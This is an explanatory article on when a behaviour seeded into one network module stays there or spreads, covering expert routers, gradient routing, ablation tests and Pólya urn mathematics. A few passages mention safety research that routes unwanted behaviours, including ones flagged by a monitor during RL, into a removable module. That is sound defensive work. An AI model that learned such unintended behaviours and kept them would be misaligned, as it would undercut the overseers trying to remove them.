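# When Routing a Behaviour to One Module Sustains Itself, and When the Behaviour Spreads

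## What does it mean for a module to capture a behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. Some networks consist partly of modules, which are sets of parameters that an engineer can switch on or off as a unit. A module may be one of several parallel sub-networks in a layer (an expert), a small addition to a finished model (an adapter), or a block of neurons set aside in advance. A network with modules also needs a router, which selects the module that processes a given input or is trained on it.

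After a router has sent the first instances of a behaviour, such as a skill, a body of knowledge or a habit, to one module, later instances may keep collecting there although nobody assigns them to it, or training may spread them across the rest of the network. Which of these happens matters in practice in at least two areas. Large language models such as Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 contain layers of experts, and *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) describes specialisation among those experts as essential to getting value from the extra parameters. AI safety researchers have also tried to confine an unwanted ability to one module so that they can delete it afterwards, usually with labels for only some of the examples that teach the ability.

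### How a network learns

Training uses a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Boston University's *Neural Networks I* works through a single update on a network with four parameters. For an input whose correct answer is 0, the network outputs −2, and the loss (half the squared error) is 2. One of the weights has a gradient of 4, so a learning rate of 0.05 takes it from 1 to 0.8. After all four parameters are updated this way, the output is −0.935 and the loss is 0.437. Training a large model repeats this step many times on batches of examples. Routers make use of the fact that an example contributes nothing to a parameter's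 update when the parameter's gradient on that example is zero.

### Two kinds of router

The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes learned routing, in which training shapes the router, from fixed routing, in which people decide beforehand which modules to use.

The usual learned router is a trained gate inside a layer of experts. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the gate makes a fresh choice for each one. It holds one list of weights per expert, and from these and the token's internal representation x it computes a score z for each expert. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and drops the others. A function called softmax then turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one:

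$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and y is the output of the layer. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two do not run. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built such layers with up to thousands of experts and trained the gate with the same gradient updates as the rest of the network.

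The second kind of router is a rule based on labels. It has no scores and nothing to train, and it acts only on learning. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the person training the network attaches a mask to each example. The mask multiplies the gradients as they pass back through the network, most often by 1 (let it pass) or 0 (block it). An example with a given label can therefore change one chosen region and leave the others as they were.

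### Where an input is processed and where it is learned

With a trained gate, only the experts that process a token learn from it. An expert outside the top k contributes nothing to the output for that token, so it receives no gradient from the prediction error. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that the gate's list of weights for an unselected expert also receives no gradient from the token, unless training includes a load-balancing loss. This extra penalty, which pushes the gate to use its experts equally often, sends some gradient to every list.

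Under a label rule, a module can help produce the answer to an example without learning from it. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks only on the backward pass, when the gradients are computed, and leave the forward pass unchanged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) sorts its training data into three classes. Examples confidently labelled as the target behaviour run through the whole network but update only the module reserved for it. Unlabelled examples run through the whole network and can update all of it. For examples confidently labelled as something else, the reserved module is off, and only the remaining parameters learn.

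With a trained gate, counting the tokens sent to each expert reveals a good deal about where learning took place. Under a label rule this count is uninformative, because every module processes every unlabelled example, so the learning has to be measured another way. Shilov and colleagues compare the size of the gradient in each group of parameters with the size of the parameters. They add that size alone may be an incomplete measure, since two updates of equal size can point in quite different directions.

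### A running example

Suppose a network with two modules, A and B, trains on 1,000 English stories and 1,000 Spanish ones, and the behaviour of interest is competence in Spanish. 200 of the Spanish stories are labelled, and the router sends these to A, a step called seeding. The other 800 are unlabelled and mixed in with the English stories.

If the router is a trained gate, the developer overrides it for the 200 labelled stories and lets it route the 800 unlabelled ones. If the router is a label rule, the 200 update only A, while the 800 can update both modules in proportions that the gradients determine. In both cases, A's share is the fraction of the processing or learning of unlabelled Spanish that happens in A. Either module may already have a share when the first unlabelled stories arrive, so suppose A's is three quarters.

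A's share of new Spanish stories may then climb, because each story that goes to A makes the next one more likely to go there, until A gets nearly all of them. The share may also stay where the seeding put it, with A getting about 600 of the 800 stories and B about 200. Or it may drift down to 65 per cent, then 55, until the modules split new stories equally and the head start no longer affects where learning goes.

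Here, a seeded module captures a behaviour if it takes most of the later instances that nobody assigned to it, and the behaviour spreads if the module's share shrinks. A module whose share stays at three quarters therefore counts as having captured the behaviour, while one whose share stays at two fifths does not. The dynamics are the same in both cases, and neither shows that the module's lead reinforces itself, because only a rising share would show that.

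The count should exclude the 200 labelled stories. If A got exactly half of the unlabelled stories, it would still have 600 of the 1,000 in total, but that majority would come from the labels. The labelled stories may all come first, or they may appear throughout training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the second arrangement in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They add two adapters to a language model, and at every step of training a monitor flags some of the model's attempts as bad behaviour. Flagged attempts update one adapter, and the rest update both. Because this set-up supplies new labelled examples throughout training, continued capture is weaker evidence of a self-sustaining process than it would be if the labelling had stopped.

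### Capture is not routing collapse

A trained gate can also fail through routing collapse, in which it sends nearly all inputs of every kind to a few experts. This looks like capture if only one behaviour is examined. Shazeer and colleagues saw their gate drift towards this state and called the imbalance "self-reinforcing", because favoured experts train faster and the gate then selects them more. *Robust Experts* (2025) notes that the neglected experts may receive no gradient and can become dead units that never learn.

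Capture concerns one behaviour and may be what the developer wants, whereas collapse concerns the whole stream of inputs and wastes most of the network. In the running example, collapse onto A would send all 800 unlabelled Spanish stories to A, but it would send the English there too. Anyone who looked only at the Spanish would record a perfect capture. The two can also occur separately, since individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the total load stays balanced, as Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) point out in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*.

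Falke and colleagues keep the two apart with a pair of measures. Routing purity takes, for each expert, the largest fraction of its tokens that comes from a single domain (in their experiments, a language), and averages over the experts. Expert utilization adds up each expert's share of all tokens but counts no expert for more than an equal share. With two modules, both measures run from 0.5 to 1. Applied to the running example, with stories in place of tokens and an idle module left out of the average, they give:

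| Where the stories go | Routing purity | Expert utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to A, English to B | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each language split equally between A and B | 0.5 | 1 |

Purity does not measure which module holds a behaviour. If all the English went to A and all the Spanish to B, both measures would again equal 1, even though A would have lost the behaviour it was seeded with. A test of capture must therefore check both whether a module holds the behaviour and which module it is.

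*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) uses a related measure, the mutual information between an input's domain and the expert selected for it. This is zero when every domain uses the experts in the same proportions. With seven equally common domains, it reaches its maximum of about 1.95 when each expert is selected for inputs from only one domain. Shuffling the domain labels lowers it to 0.0007, so the measure does not find specialisation where none exists. Overall use of the 64 experts was close to uniform in every model reported, which rules out collapse as the reason for any low value.

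Load balancing, the standard remedy for collapse, can also hinder capture. Falke and colleagues note that requiring equal use of the experts within a single text forces closely related tokens to go to different experts. Part of a Spanish story would then have to go to B, however well A handled Spanish.

### Testing for capture by ablation

Counts and gradients measure how much each module was used and updated. To find out where the ability resides, researchers use ablation. They set a module's contribution to zero and test what the rest of the network can still do. In the running example, this means measuring the loss on new Spanish stories with both modules on, and again with A off. Suppose the loss is 2 with both on, and 6 for a similar network that has never seen Spanish. A loss of 5.8 with A off would mean that B and the shared parameters have almost none of the network's ability in Spanish,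 while a loss of 2.3 would mean that they have most of it.

The second result doesn't show whether A has also learned Spanish, since both modules may have fully learned it. Switching off B instead answers that question. Ward and colleagues measure their model during training with both adapters on and with each on alone.

The test also needs controls, because removing any part of a network may do harm. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) zeroed the 10 per cent of expert neurons that ranked highest for code, and scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, fell to 0.40 per cent or less in all six models. Removing the same number of low-importance neurons left the scores within five points of the original. As a further control for a seeded module, Ward and colleagues train the same two adapters without routing and then remove the same one,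 since any loss in that case cannot be due to seeding.

A could have learned all its Spanish from the 200 labelled stories, which leaves open what effect the 800 unlabelled ones had. To find out, we can compare the seeded network without A to a network that discards the 200 and trains all its parameters on the 800. If the seeded network without A is worse at Spanish, then something kept B from learning as much from the unlabelled stories as it otherwise would have. Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues both use this comparison, which they call data filtering.

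That a gate selects an expert is poor evidence that the network depends on it. *From Observation to Intervention*, a 2026 audit of expert importance, removed active experts from the language model OLMoE, starting with the one the gate weighted most heavily. Removing that expert raised the average loss by only 0.009 to 0.082 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), depending on the layer. With seven removed, the median rise was still below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, although in the last layer tested the loss rose sharply for a minority of tokens. A gate could therefore send every Spanish story to A even if the network would perform quite well on those stories without A.

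Ablation can also understate a module's role because other components often appear to compensate after a removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four language models judging statements true or false. They argue that many of the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and that the removal only releases this opposition. Replacing a component's output with zero is also somewhat arbitrary because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes, zero need not be a neutral state for a component. Common alternatives are to substitute the component's average output or its output on a contrasting input.

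The opposite error is to mistake a damaged network for one that lacks the ability. Loss on Spanish text may rise sharply after an ablation only because the network now gives Spanish words far too little probability, which a little adjustment would fix. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by recalibrating the output probabilities before they compare losses. Cloud and colleagues retrain the ablated network briefly, in one experiment on 64 stories of the kind targeted for removal, and record the lowest loss it reaches. This retraining matters because in one of their larger models, ablation at first raised the loss on ordinary web text more than on the targeted biology text, and the order reversed only after retraining.

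## When does an early lead in an urn become permanent?

A seeded module starts ahead of the others, and its share of later instances can then rise, hold or fall. A simple urn model can produce all three outcomes. An urn is a container of coloured balls in which each draw changes the odds of the next. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the classical version in 1923, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers the many models derived from it and their uses in statistics, biology and economics. Here each colour stands for a module, each draw for one unassigned instance of the behaviour, and the number of balls of a colour for that module's strength.

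### Pólya's urn

Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds one more ball of the same colour. Suppose the urn holds 8 balls of colour A and 2 of colour B, so that A's share is 0.8. If A comes up, its share becomes 9/11, and if B comes up, A's share becomes 8/11. Weighting these by their chances gives the expected share after one draw:

$$0.8 \times \frac{9}{11} + 0.2 \times \frac{8}{11} = 0.8$$

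The terms cancel in the same way for any starting numbers, so A's expected share never changes. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. A's share also stays between 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale always settles down to a limit. This limit varies randomly from run to run. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes.

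The probability of a sequence of draws depends on how many A's and B's it contains, not on their order. Starting from 8 A's and 2 B's, the sequence A, A, B has probability 8/10 × 9/11 × 2/12, and B, A, A has the same probability, 2/10 × 8/11 × 9/12. The urn is therefore equivalent to a procedure without feedback, and *First to reach $n$ game* (2025) uses this equivalence in a proof. In that procedure, a number is picked once from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. Every draw then gives A with that probability, independently of past draws, so the long-run share of A equals the number picked at the start.

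If the urn starts with 8 balls of A and 2 of B, A's long-run share follows a Beta(8,2) distribution, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The share ends above one half 98 per cent of the time, above 0.9 about 22 per cent of the time, and below 0.6 about 7 per cent of the time. With 80 balls of A and 20 of B, the mean is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is only 0.04, and the chance that A loses its majority in the long run is about two in ten billion. A single draw of B lowers A's share from 0.80 to 0.73 in the small urn, but only to 0.79 in the large one.

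So under Pólya's rule an early lead becomes permanent, but it doesn't grow on average. Because the rule is equivalent to a fixed chance, someone who watched a module take a steady 80 per cent of new instances could not tell from that one record whether each instance had made the next more likely to go there, or whether the module had had an 80 per cent chance all along.

### Feedback stronger or weaker than linear

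In Pólya's urn the chance of a colour is proportional to its count. The general version replaces the count k with some function F(k), so that with a balls of A and b of B,

$$P(\text{next ball is A}) = \frac{F(a)}{F(a)+F(b)}$$

The usual choice is F(k) = k^β, where β is the feedback exponent. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) trace the general model to Hill, Lane and Sudderth and describe how the economist Brian Arthur applied it to competing technologies. For instance, a customer may prefer an electric car because earlier buyers have made it worthwhile to build charging stations.

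With 8 balls of A and 2 of B, the next ball is A with probability 0.67 if β is 0.5, 0.80 if β is 1, and 0.94 if β is 2. Since A's current share is 0.80, its expected share falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. Over infinitely many draws, the shares of two colours both converge to one half if β is below 1, whatever the starting counts. If β is 1, they converge to a random split. If β is above 1, one colour always gains a monopoly, meaning that only that colour is added from some draw onward.

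Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, offer a rough way to see how fast this happens. They treat the counts x and y as smooth quantities that grow in proportion to their chances, which gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{y^{\beta}}{x^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad y^{1-\beta} = x^{1-\beta} + c \quad (\beta \neq 1)$$

They present this as a heuristic, since it ignores chance, but it does well once one colour is clearly ahead. Starting from 100 and 200 balls with β = 2, it predicts that the smaller colour will have 196 balls when the urn holds 10,000, and their exact calculation gives an average just above 197. Applied to an urn that starts with 80 balls of A and 20 of B, it gives these shares for A:

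| Feedback exponent β | At 100 balls | At 10,000 balls | At 10 million balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.997 | 1.00 |

Near β = 1, the long-run result is little help in predicting a run of ordinary length. With β = 0.9, the lead is certain to vanish eventually, yet A still has 61 per cent of the balls after ten million draws. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote the general rate for β between one half and 1. The gap between A's share and one half shrinks in proportion to n^(β−1), where n is the number of draws. With β = 0.9, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many draws.

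In the example of the Spanish stories, too, a single run would be poor evidence on whether module A's lead was growing or fading. Suppose that A's three-quarter share corresponds to 150 balls against 50 when the first unlabelled story arrives, and that 800 more draws follow. The smooth approximation puts A's final share at 0.72 if β is 0.9 and at 0.78 if β is 1.1. In Pólya's urn, where the expected share stays at 0.75, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.03 over those draws, which is about as large as either shift.

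A colour can also keep the lead forever while its share of the urn shrinks to one half. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, one colour eventually stays ahead for good when the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is infinite but the sum of 1/F(k)² is finite. If F is a power of k with exponent β, this means that β is above one half and at most 1. When β is below 1, the leader's surplus becomes negligible relative to the total, so in the terms used for modules the behaviour has spread.

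### Why monopoly is certain above β = 1

The standard proof replaces the urn with a race between independent clocks, one for each colour. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, explains it clearly and traces the idea to Rubin. When a colour has k balls, its next ball arrives after an exponentially distributed wait with mean 1/F(k), so a colour with strong feedback and many balls gains new ones quickly.

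If A's and B's exponential clocks start together, A's rings first with probability F(a)/(F(a)+F(b)), which is the urn's rule. Exponential waits are also memoryless, so if A's clock rings while B's is still running, B's remaining wait has the same distribution as a fresh one. The urn's rule therefore applies again after every ball, and the order in which the clocks ring has the same distribution as the order of draws from the urn.

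Now add up all the waits of one colour. The expected time for it to receive infinitely many balls is

$$\frac{1}{F(k_0)} + \frac{1}{F(k_0+1)} + \frac{1}{F(k_0+2)} + \cdots$$

where k₀ is its starting count. If this sum is finite, the colour's count reaches infinity at some finite moment, called its explosion time. Two colours have no chance of exploding at exactly the same moment. When the earlier explosion comes, the other colour has received only a finite number of balls, and in the urn it never receives another, because infinitely many draws have already taken place. With β = 2 and a start of 8 and 2, the expected explosion times are about 0.13 for A and 0.64 for B. The actual times vary around these averages, so B can still win the race.

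If the sum of 1/F(k) is infinite for both colours, neither explodes and both keep receiving balls forever. Gottfried and Grosskinsky state that monopoly has probability 1 if the sum is finite for at least one colour, and probability 0 otherwise. For F(k) = k^β, the sum is 1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + ..., which is finite exactly when β is above 1. Only a colour with a finite sum can gain the monopoly. If A's feedback were k² and B's were k, A would be certain to gain the monopoly even if it began with one ball and B with a thousand.

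The criterion also distinguishes monopoly from a case that looks much the same in practice. With F(k) = k log k, feedback is slightly stronger than linear, but the sum is still infinite. One colour's share then tends to 1, although the other colour continues to be drawn forever, more and more rarely. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call this a weak monopoly.

### The value of a head start

The strictest form of permanence is that A takes every later draw. When B has one ball and β = 2, the chance of this is a product over all the counts k that A would pass through, starting from its initial count a:

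$$\prod_{k=a}^{\infty} \frac{k^2}{k^2+1}$$

Drinea and colleagues give this formula, for a general exponent, for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour. The product is about 0.27 from that start, 0.54 from 2 against 1, and 0.76 from 4 against 1. Because the first draw from one ball of each colour leaves 2 against 1, the colour drawn first will take all the later draws about 54% of the time.

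Under linear feedback the same chance is zero. Starting from 4 against 1, the probability that A comes up m times in a row is 4/(4+m), which is below 4 per cent for 100 draws and falls towards zero as m grows. So B is certain to come up eventually, and to keep coming up after that.

A clean sweep is a much stronger condition than monopoly, and the probabilities of the two change differently as the number of balls grows. A has the same share with 8 balls against 2 as with 4 against 1, but its chance of a sweep drops from 0.76 to 0.59, because B's two balls give it more chances of at least one success. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that for any fixed β above 1, the chance of a sweep falls to zero as the urn gets larger with the same starting shares. A's chance of eventual monopoly rises to 1 as the urn grows in this way. When the urn starts with many balls, the leader is therefore almost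 certain to gain the monopoly, though the other colour will still gain some balls along the way.

### How large a lead must be in a full urn

Suppose two colours have already been competing for a while, or both start with many balls. Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004), in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, worked out how much of a lead decides the outcome when β is above 1. Let a be half the total number of balls. If one colour has

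$$a + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{a}{4\beta-2}}$$

balls, its chance of the monopoly approaches Φ(λ) as a grows, where Φ(λ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below λ. The lead that matters is therefore of the order of the square root of the number of balls. The proof uses the clocks again. Each explosion time is a sum of many small independent waits, so it is approximately normal, and the question becomes how often one normal variable falls below another.

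They compared this formula with numerical calculations for an urn of 200 balls:

| Balls of the leading colour, out of 200 | Chance of monopoly, β = 1.5 | Chance of monopoly, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 103 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 105 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 110 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The normal estimate was within 0.002 of every calculated value. A colour with 55 per cent of the balls in an urn of 200 is nearly certain to win. In an urn of 20,000 balls with β = 2, the formula gives a colour the same 99 per cent chance if it has 10,100 balls, or 50.5 per cent. These leads are much smaller than the three to one of the Spanish example, so if routing behaved like an urn with β well above 1, modest seeding would be enough to settle which module wins.

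The exponent β only mildly affects which colour wins, but it enormously affects how long winning takes. Under the smooth approximation, if β is 2, a colour with 55 per cent of an urn reaches 75 per cent once the number of balls has grown 6.6-fold. If β is 1.1, the number must grow about 28 million-fold. A lead can therefore be safe in principle and still show no visible growth over any realistic number of draws.

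Oliveira also shows that an established lead rarely slips back. If β is above 1 and one colour has 52 per cent of a large urn, then with very high probability its share will never again drop to 51 per cent. An urn that starts nearly empty can take a long time to reach that point. The chance that the losing colour still has a substantial share after n balls falls only in proportion to n^(1−β). When β is 2, doubling the number of balls halves this chance, but when β is 1.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many balls.

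Exact calculations by Drinea and colleagues, starting with one ball of each colour, show the same contrast. With β = 2, there was an 86 per cent chance that one colour had five balls or fewer when the urn held 1,000 balls. With β = 1.1, the chance that one colour made up more than 80 per cent of the urn was still below 80 per cent at a million balls.

### Colours that grow at different rates

So far, the colours differ only in their starting counts. Modules may also differ in how well they suit a behaviour. The simplest way to include this is to give each colour its own constant factor α, so that F(k) = αk^β, with a larger α for the better suited module. Suppose A starts ahead, 80 balls to 20, but B has the larger α.

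Under linear feedback, B's share tends to 1 whatever the starting counts. Janson (2025), in *A Note on Polya Urns*, gives a short proof for a closely related urn, in which a draw of B adds more balls than a draw of A. In the clock version, both colours' counts grow exponentially, but B's grows at a higher rate, so the ratio of A's count to B's shrinks exponentially whatever A's finite head start. A is still drawn occasionally, even as its share goes to zero.

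How soon B catches up depends heavily on the size of its advantage. If A's factor is 1 and B's is α, then, ignoring chance, A grows as 80e^t and B as 20e^(αt). With a factor of 2, B catches up when the urn holds about 640 balls. With a factor of 1.1, it catches up at about 170 million, which can again be far beyond the end of any actual run. Luck in the early draws could easily change that figure several times over.

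When feedback is weaker than linear (β below 1), both colours settle at fixed shares that don't depend on the starting counts. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that these shares are proportional to α^(1/(1−β)). A twofold advantage gives B two thirds of the draws if β is 0, four fifths if β is 0.5, and 99.9 per cent if β is 0.9. As β rises towards 1, a small difference in suitability is therefore enough to give the better colour nearly all the draws.

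Above β = 1, a less suited colour can win from its head start. For large urns Gottfried and Grosskinsky find that the monopoly goes, with a probability approaching 1, to the colour with the larger value of

$$\alpha \times (\text{starting share})^{\beta-1}$$

With β = 2 and shares of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, A wins unless B's factor is more than four times A's. With β = 1.1, a 15 per cent advantage is enough for B to win. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes the balancing share as a boundary between two basins, each leading to a different monopoly. The boundary is at one half when the colours are equally suited and shifts when they are not. In a small urn, either colour can still win from either side, because a few lucky draws can move the share across the boundary.

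A head start can thus protect a poorly suited module, but it does so strongly only if β is well above 1. When β is just above 1, a slight disadvantage in suitability outweighs a four-to-one lead. With exponential feedback, where F(k) = αe^k, the starting counts alone decide the winner in a large urn, regardless of α.

### Urns whose additions grow over time

In all these urns, a later draw counts for less than an earlier one because each adds a fixed number of balls to a growing total. If the additions grow too, later draws keep more of their influence. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Pólya Urn*, studied linear feedback in which the n-th draw adds σₙ balls of the drawn colour. Monopoly is then possible without superlinear feedback.

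The chance that B never comes up shows why. In an urn that starts with 8 balls for A and 2 for B and adds one ball after each draw, this chance is zero. If the n-th draw adds n balls instead, B's two balls become a tiny fraction of the urn so quickly that the chance is about 0.22. Sidorova shows that monopoly has a positive probability exactly when the sum of 1/τₙ is finite, where τₙ is the total number of balls after n draws. The sum is infinite if, for example, the additions grow like the logarithm of n or more slowly. If the additions grow exponentially, monopoly is certain.

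When an urn grows exponentially, each draw adds a fixed fraction of the whole urn, so a single draw of B can wipe out most of A's lead. The draws swing between the colours until one happens to come up so many times in a row that the other is never drawn again. The resulting monopoly owes more to luck than to the seeding.

Additions can also grow while feedback is stronger than linear. Ruszel and Thacker (2022), in *Positive Reinforced Generalized Time-Dependent Pólya Urns via Stochastic Approximation*, let each of the σₙ balls choose its colour separately, with chances that depend on the current shares. They prove that one colour eventually receives every new ball, for any number of colours and for a class of feedback functions that includes every power above 1. Their proof allows the additions to grow like a power of n but not exponentially, because the random variation in very large additions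 would overwhelm the tendency they analyse. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) treats two colours and distinguishes monopoly from dominance, in which one colour's share becomes negligible. Ruszel and Thacker note that under some growth conditions a colour can dominate without ever gaining a monopoly.

### Being drawn and being right

An urn adds a ball of whichever colour is drawn, whether or not that colour was a good choice. In the Spanish example, A would grow stronger with every Spanish story that reached it, even if it predicted the story badly and B would have predicted it well. The factor α partly corrects for this by letting a better suited colour grow faster, but α is fixed in advance, while a module's suitability changes as it learns. Other models add balls only after a success, or let a draw for one kind of input strengthen a colour for other kinds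 too.

Balls never leave the urn, so a colour's count cannot fall, and its rival can gain on it only by receiving more balls. Training, however, can weaken a module directly, since an update that lowers the loss on one example may raise it on another. The person who sets up an urn also chooses β, and nearly everything else depends on whether β is below, at or above 1. In a network, the gradients, rather than a chosen exponent, determine how a module's current strength affects its rate of growth.

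## When does a lead on one kind of input carry over to another?

In a single urn, every draw affects all later draws. But labels often cover only part of a behaviour. For instance, the 200 labelled Spanish stories might all be fairy tales, while the unlabelled ones are mostly detective stories. Seeding then gives module A a lead on fairy tales, which may or may not carry over to the detective stories.

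### Two urns that share some draws

Qin (2023), in *Interacting Urn Models with Strong Reinforcement*, studies a model by Mickaël Launay that can represent this situation. Each kind of input has its own urn, and the colours again stand for modules. At every step each urn gains one ball. With probability 1 − p the colour depends on that urn's own contents, and with probability p it depends on the contents of both urns combined. If urn i holds aᵢ balls of A and bᵢ of B, and the two urns together hold a and b, then

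$$P(\text{urn } i \text{ gains A}) = (1-p)\,\frac{a_i^{\beta}}{a_i^{\beta}+b_i^{\beta}} + p\,\frac{a^{\beta}}{a^{\beta}+b^{\beta}}$$

where β is the feedback exponent, as before. Suppose the fairy-tale urn holds 80 balls of A and 20 of B, the detective urn holds 50 of each, and β is 2. The combined contents, 130 against 70, give A a chance of 0.78. If p is 0.3, the next detective story goes to A with probability 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

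By analogy, we can read p as how far the network treats the two kinds of input alike. At p = 0 each kind has a separate history, and at p = 1 only the joint history matters. Qin's own example is a company that does well in its local market but fails to repeat the success globally. The model treats p as fixed, but the similarity between two kinds of input can change as a network learns. The model also assumes that both kinds arrive equally often.

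With linear feedback (β = 1), Qin proves that the two urns reach the same long-run share whenever p is above zero, and that neither colour takes over completely. If the fairy-tale urn starts with 80 per cent A and an equally large detective urn starts with 50 per cent, both end at 65 per cent on average, so A gains some detective stories but loses some fairy tales. The gap between the urns shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−p), where n is the number of balls in each. To halve the gap, each urn needs about four times as many balls if p is 0.5, but about a thousand times as many if p is 0.1, so a weak link may have little effect within a run of ordinary length.

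### The threshold under exponential feedback

Stronger feedback allows each urn to settle on its own colour. The clearest case is exponential feedback, where a colour with k balls has weight ρ^k for some ρ above 1. Qin reports that Launay proved one colour is certain to monopolise both urns if p is at least one half. If p is below one half, then with positive probability A's share tends to 1 in one urn and to p in the other.

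Under exponential feedback, the colour with clearly more balls wins practically every draw. Suppose 40 per cent of draws use the combined pool (p = 0.4), the fairy-tale urn is almost all A, and the detective urn is 40 per cent A. A has the majority in both the fairy-tale urn and the pool, so it receives every fairy tale. In the detective urn, A wins the 40 per cent of draws that use the pool, and B wins the 60 per cent that use the urn's own contents. The detective urn therefore stays at 40 per cent A, and the split persists. If p were 0.6 instead, A would win 60 per cent of the detective draws through the pool alone. It would soon have the majority in that urn too, and would then win the draws from both urns.

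### The threshold under power feedback

For power feedback with β above 1, Launay proved that monopoly is certain at p = 1 and conjectured that it is certain for every p above zero. Qin disproved the conjecture. The proof treats the urns' shares as a random path that increasingly follows a smooth flow. If x and y are A's shares in the two urns, the flow moves x at the rate

$$-x + (1-p)\,h(x) + p\,h\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right), \qquad h(t)=\frac{t^{\beta}}{t^{\beta}+(1-t)^{\beta}}$$

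and moves y by the same rule with x and y exchanged. Qin shows that the shares always converge to a resting point of this flow. They reach any given stable resting point with positive probability and an unstable one with probability zero.

In a symmetrical split, A has a small share u of one urn and 1 − u of the other. The combined pool is even, so a shared draw is equally likely to pick either colour. The share u must therefore satisfy u = (1 − p)h(u) + p/2. If β is 2, the solution is u = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2. With p = 0.1, A holds about 95 per cent of one urn and 5 per cent of the other.

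This split is stable only if a small rise in A's share in both urns at once dies out. The shared draws multiply the change by βp, and each urn's own draws multiply it by (1 − p)h′(u), where h′ is the slope of h. The change dies out if these two factors add up to less than 1. For β = 2, the split is stable with a weak link (p = 0.1, where the sum is 0.31) but not with a stronger one (p = 0.3, where the sum is 1.03).

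Qin left open whether a single value of p separates the two regimes. Xia (2026), in *The Phase Transition for Domination in Two Interacting Urns with Power Reinforcement*, proves that such a value exists for every β above 1. One colour is certain to dominate both urns when p is above this value, but may or may not do so when p is below it.

For β = 2, Xia's equations give a threshold of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. As β falls towards 1, the threshold approaches 0.69 × (β − 1), so a coupling of roughly 0.07 is enough when β is 1.1. Qin shows that the threshold approaches the exponential value of one half as β grows without limit. It does not rise steadily in between. Xia proves that it is above 0.31 at β = 2.5 and below 0.31 at β = 3. Stronger feedback does not always make local preferences harder to overcome, because a higher exponent strengthens the effect of the shared draws as well as that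 of an urn's own contents.

### Which module wins the new kind

If p is above the threshold and the urns are equally large, the smooth flow takes both urns to whichever colour has the majority in the combined pool, which may not be the seeded colour. For example, if A held 80 per cent of the fairy tales and B held 90 per cent of the detective stories, B would take over both kinds, and A would lose even the inputs it was seeded with.

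Below the threshold, the outcome depends on how the new kind stands when the two histories begin to mix. The flow has a tipping point between the split and a complete win for A. Solving the equations for β = 2 gives these values, each pair showing A's share of the labelled kind and then of the new kind:

| Coupling p | A's shares in the stable split | A's shares at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
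| 0.05 | 97% and 3% | 99% and 48% |
| 0.1 | 95% and 5% | 99% and 45% |
| 0.2 | 89% and 11% | 96% and 38% |
| 0.25 | 85% and 15% | 93% and 32% |
| 0.3 | no stable split | none |

When p = 0.1 and A has 99 per cent of the fairy tales, A will also take over the detective stories if it starts with more than about 45 per cent of them. So even this weak link is enough to carry A's lead over if the detective stories start out evenly divided, but not if B leads 60 to 40 on them.

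These figures ignore chance, which has a large effect when the new kind of input has little history. Suppose the fairy-tale urn holds 80 balls of A and 20 of B, the detective urn holds one of each, β = 2 and p = 0.1. The first detective story then goes to A with probability 0.54. If it goes to B instead, A's probability of getting the next one drops to 0.27. A strong lead on fairy tales therefore does little to offset early bad luck with detective stories, unless the two kinds are closely linked.

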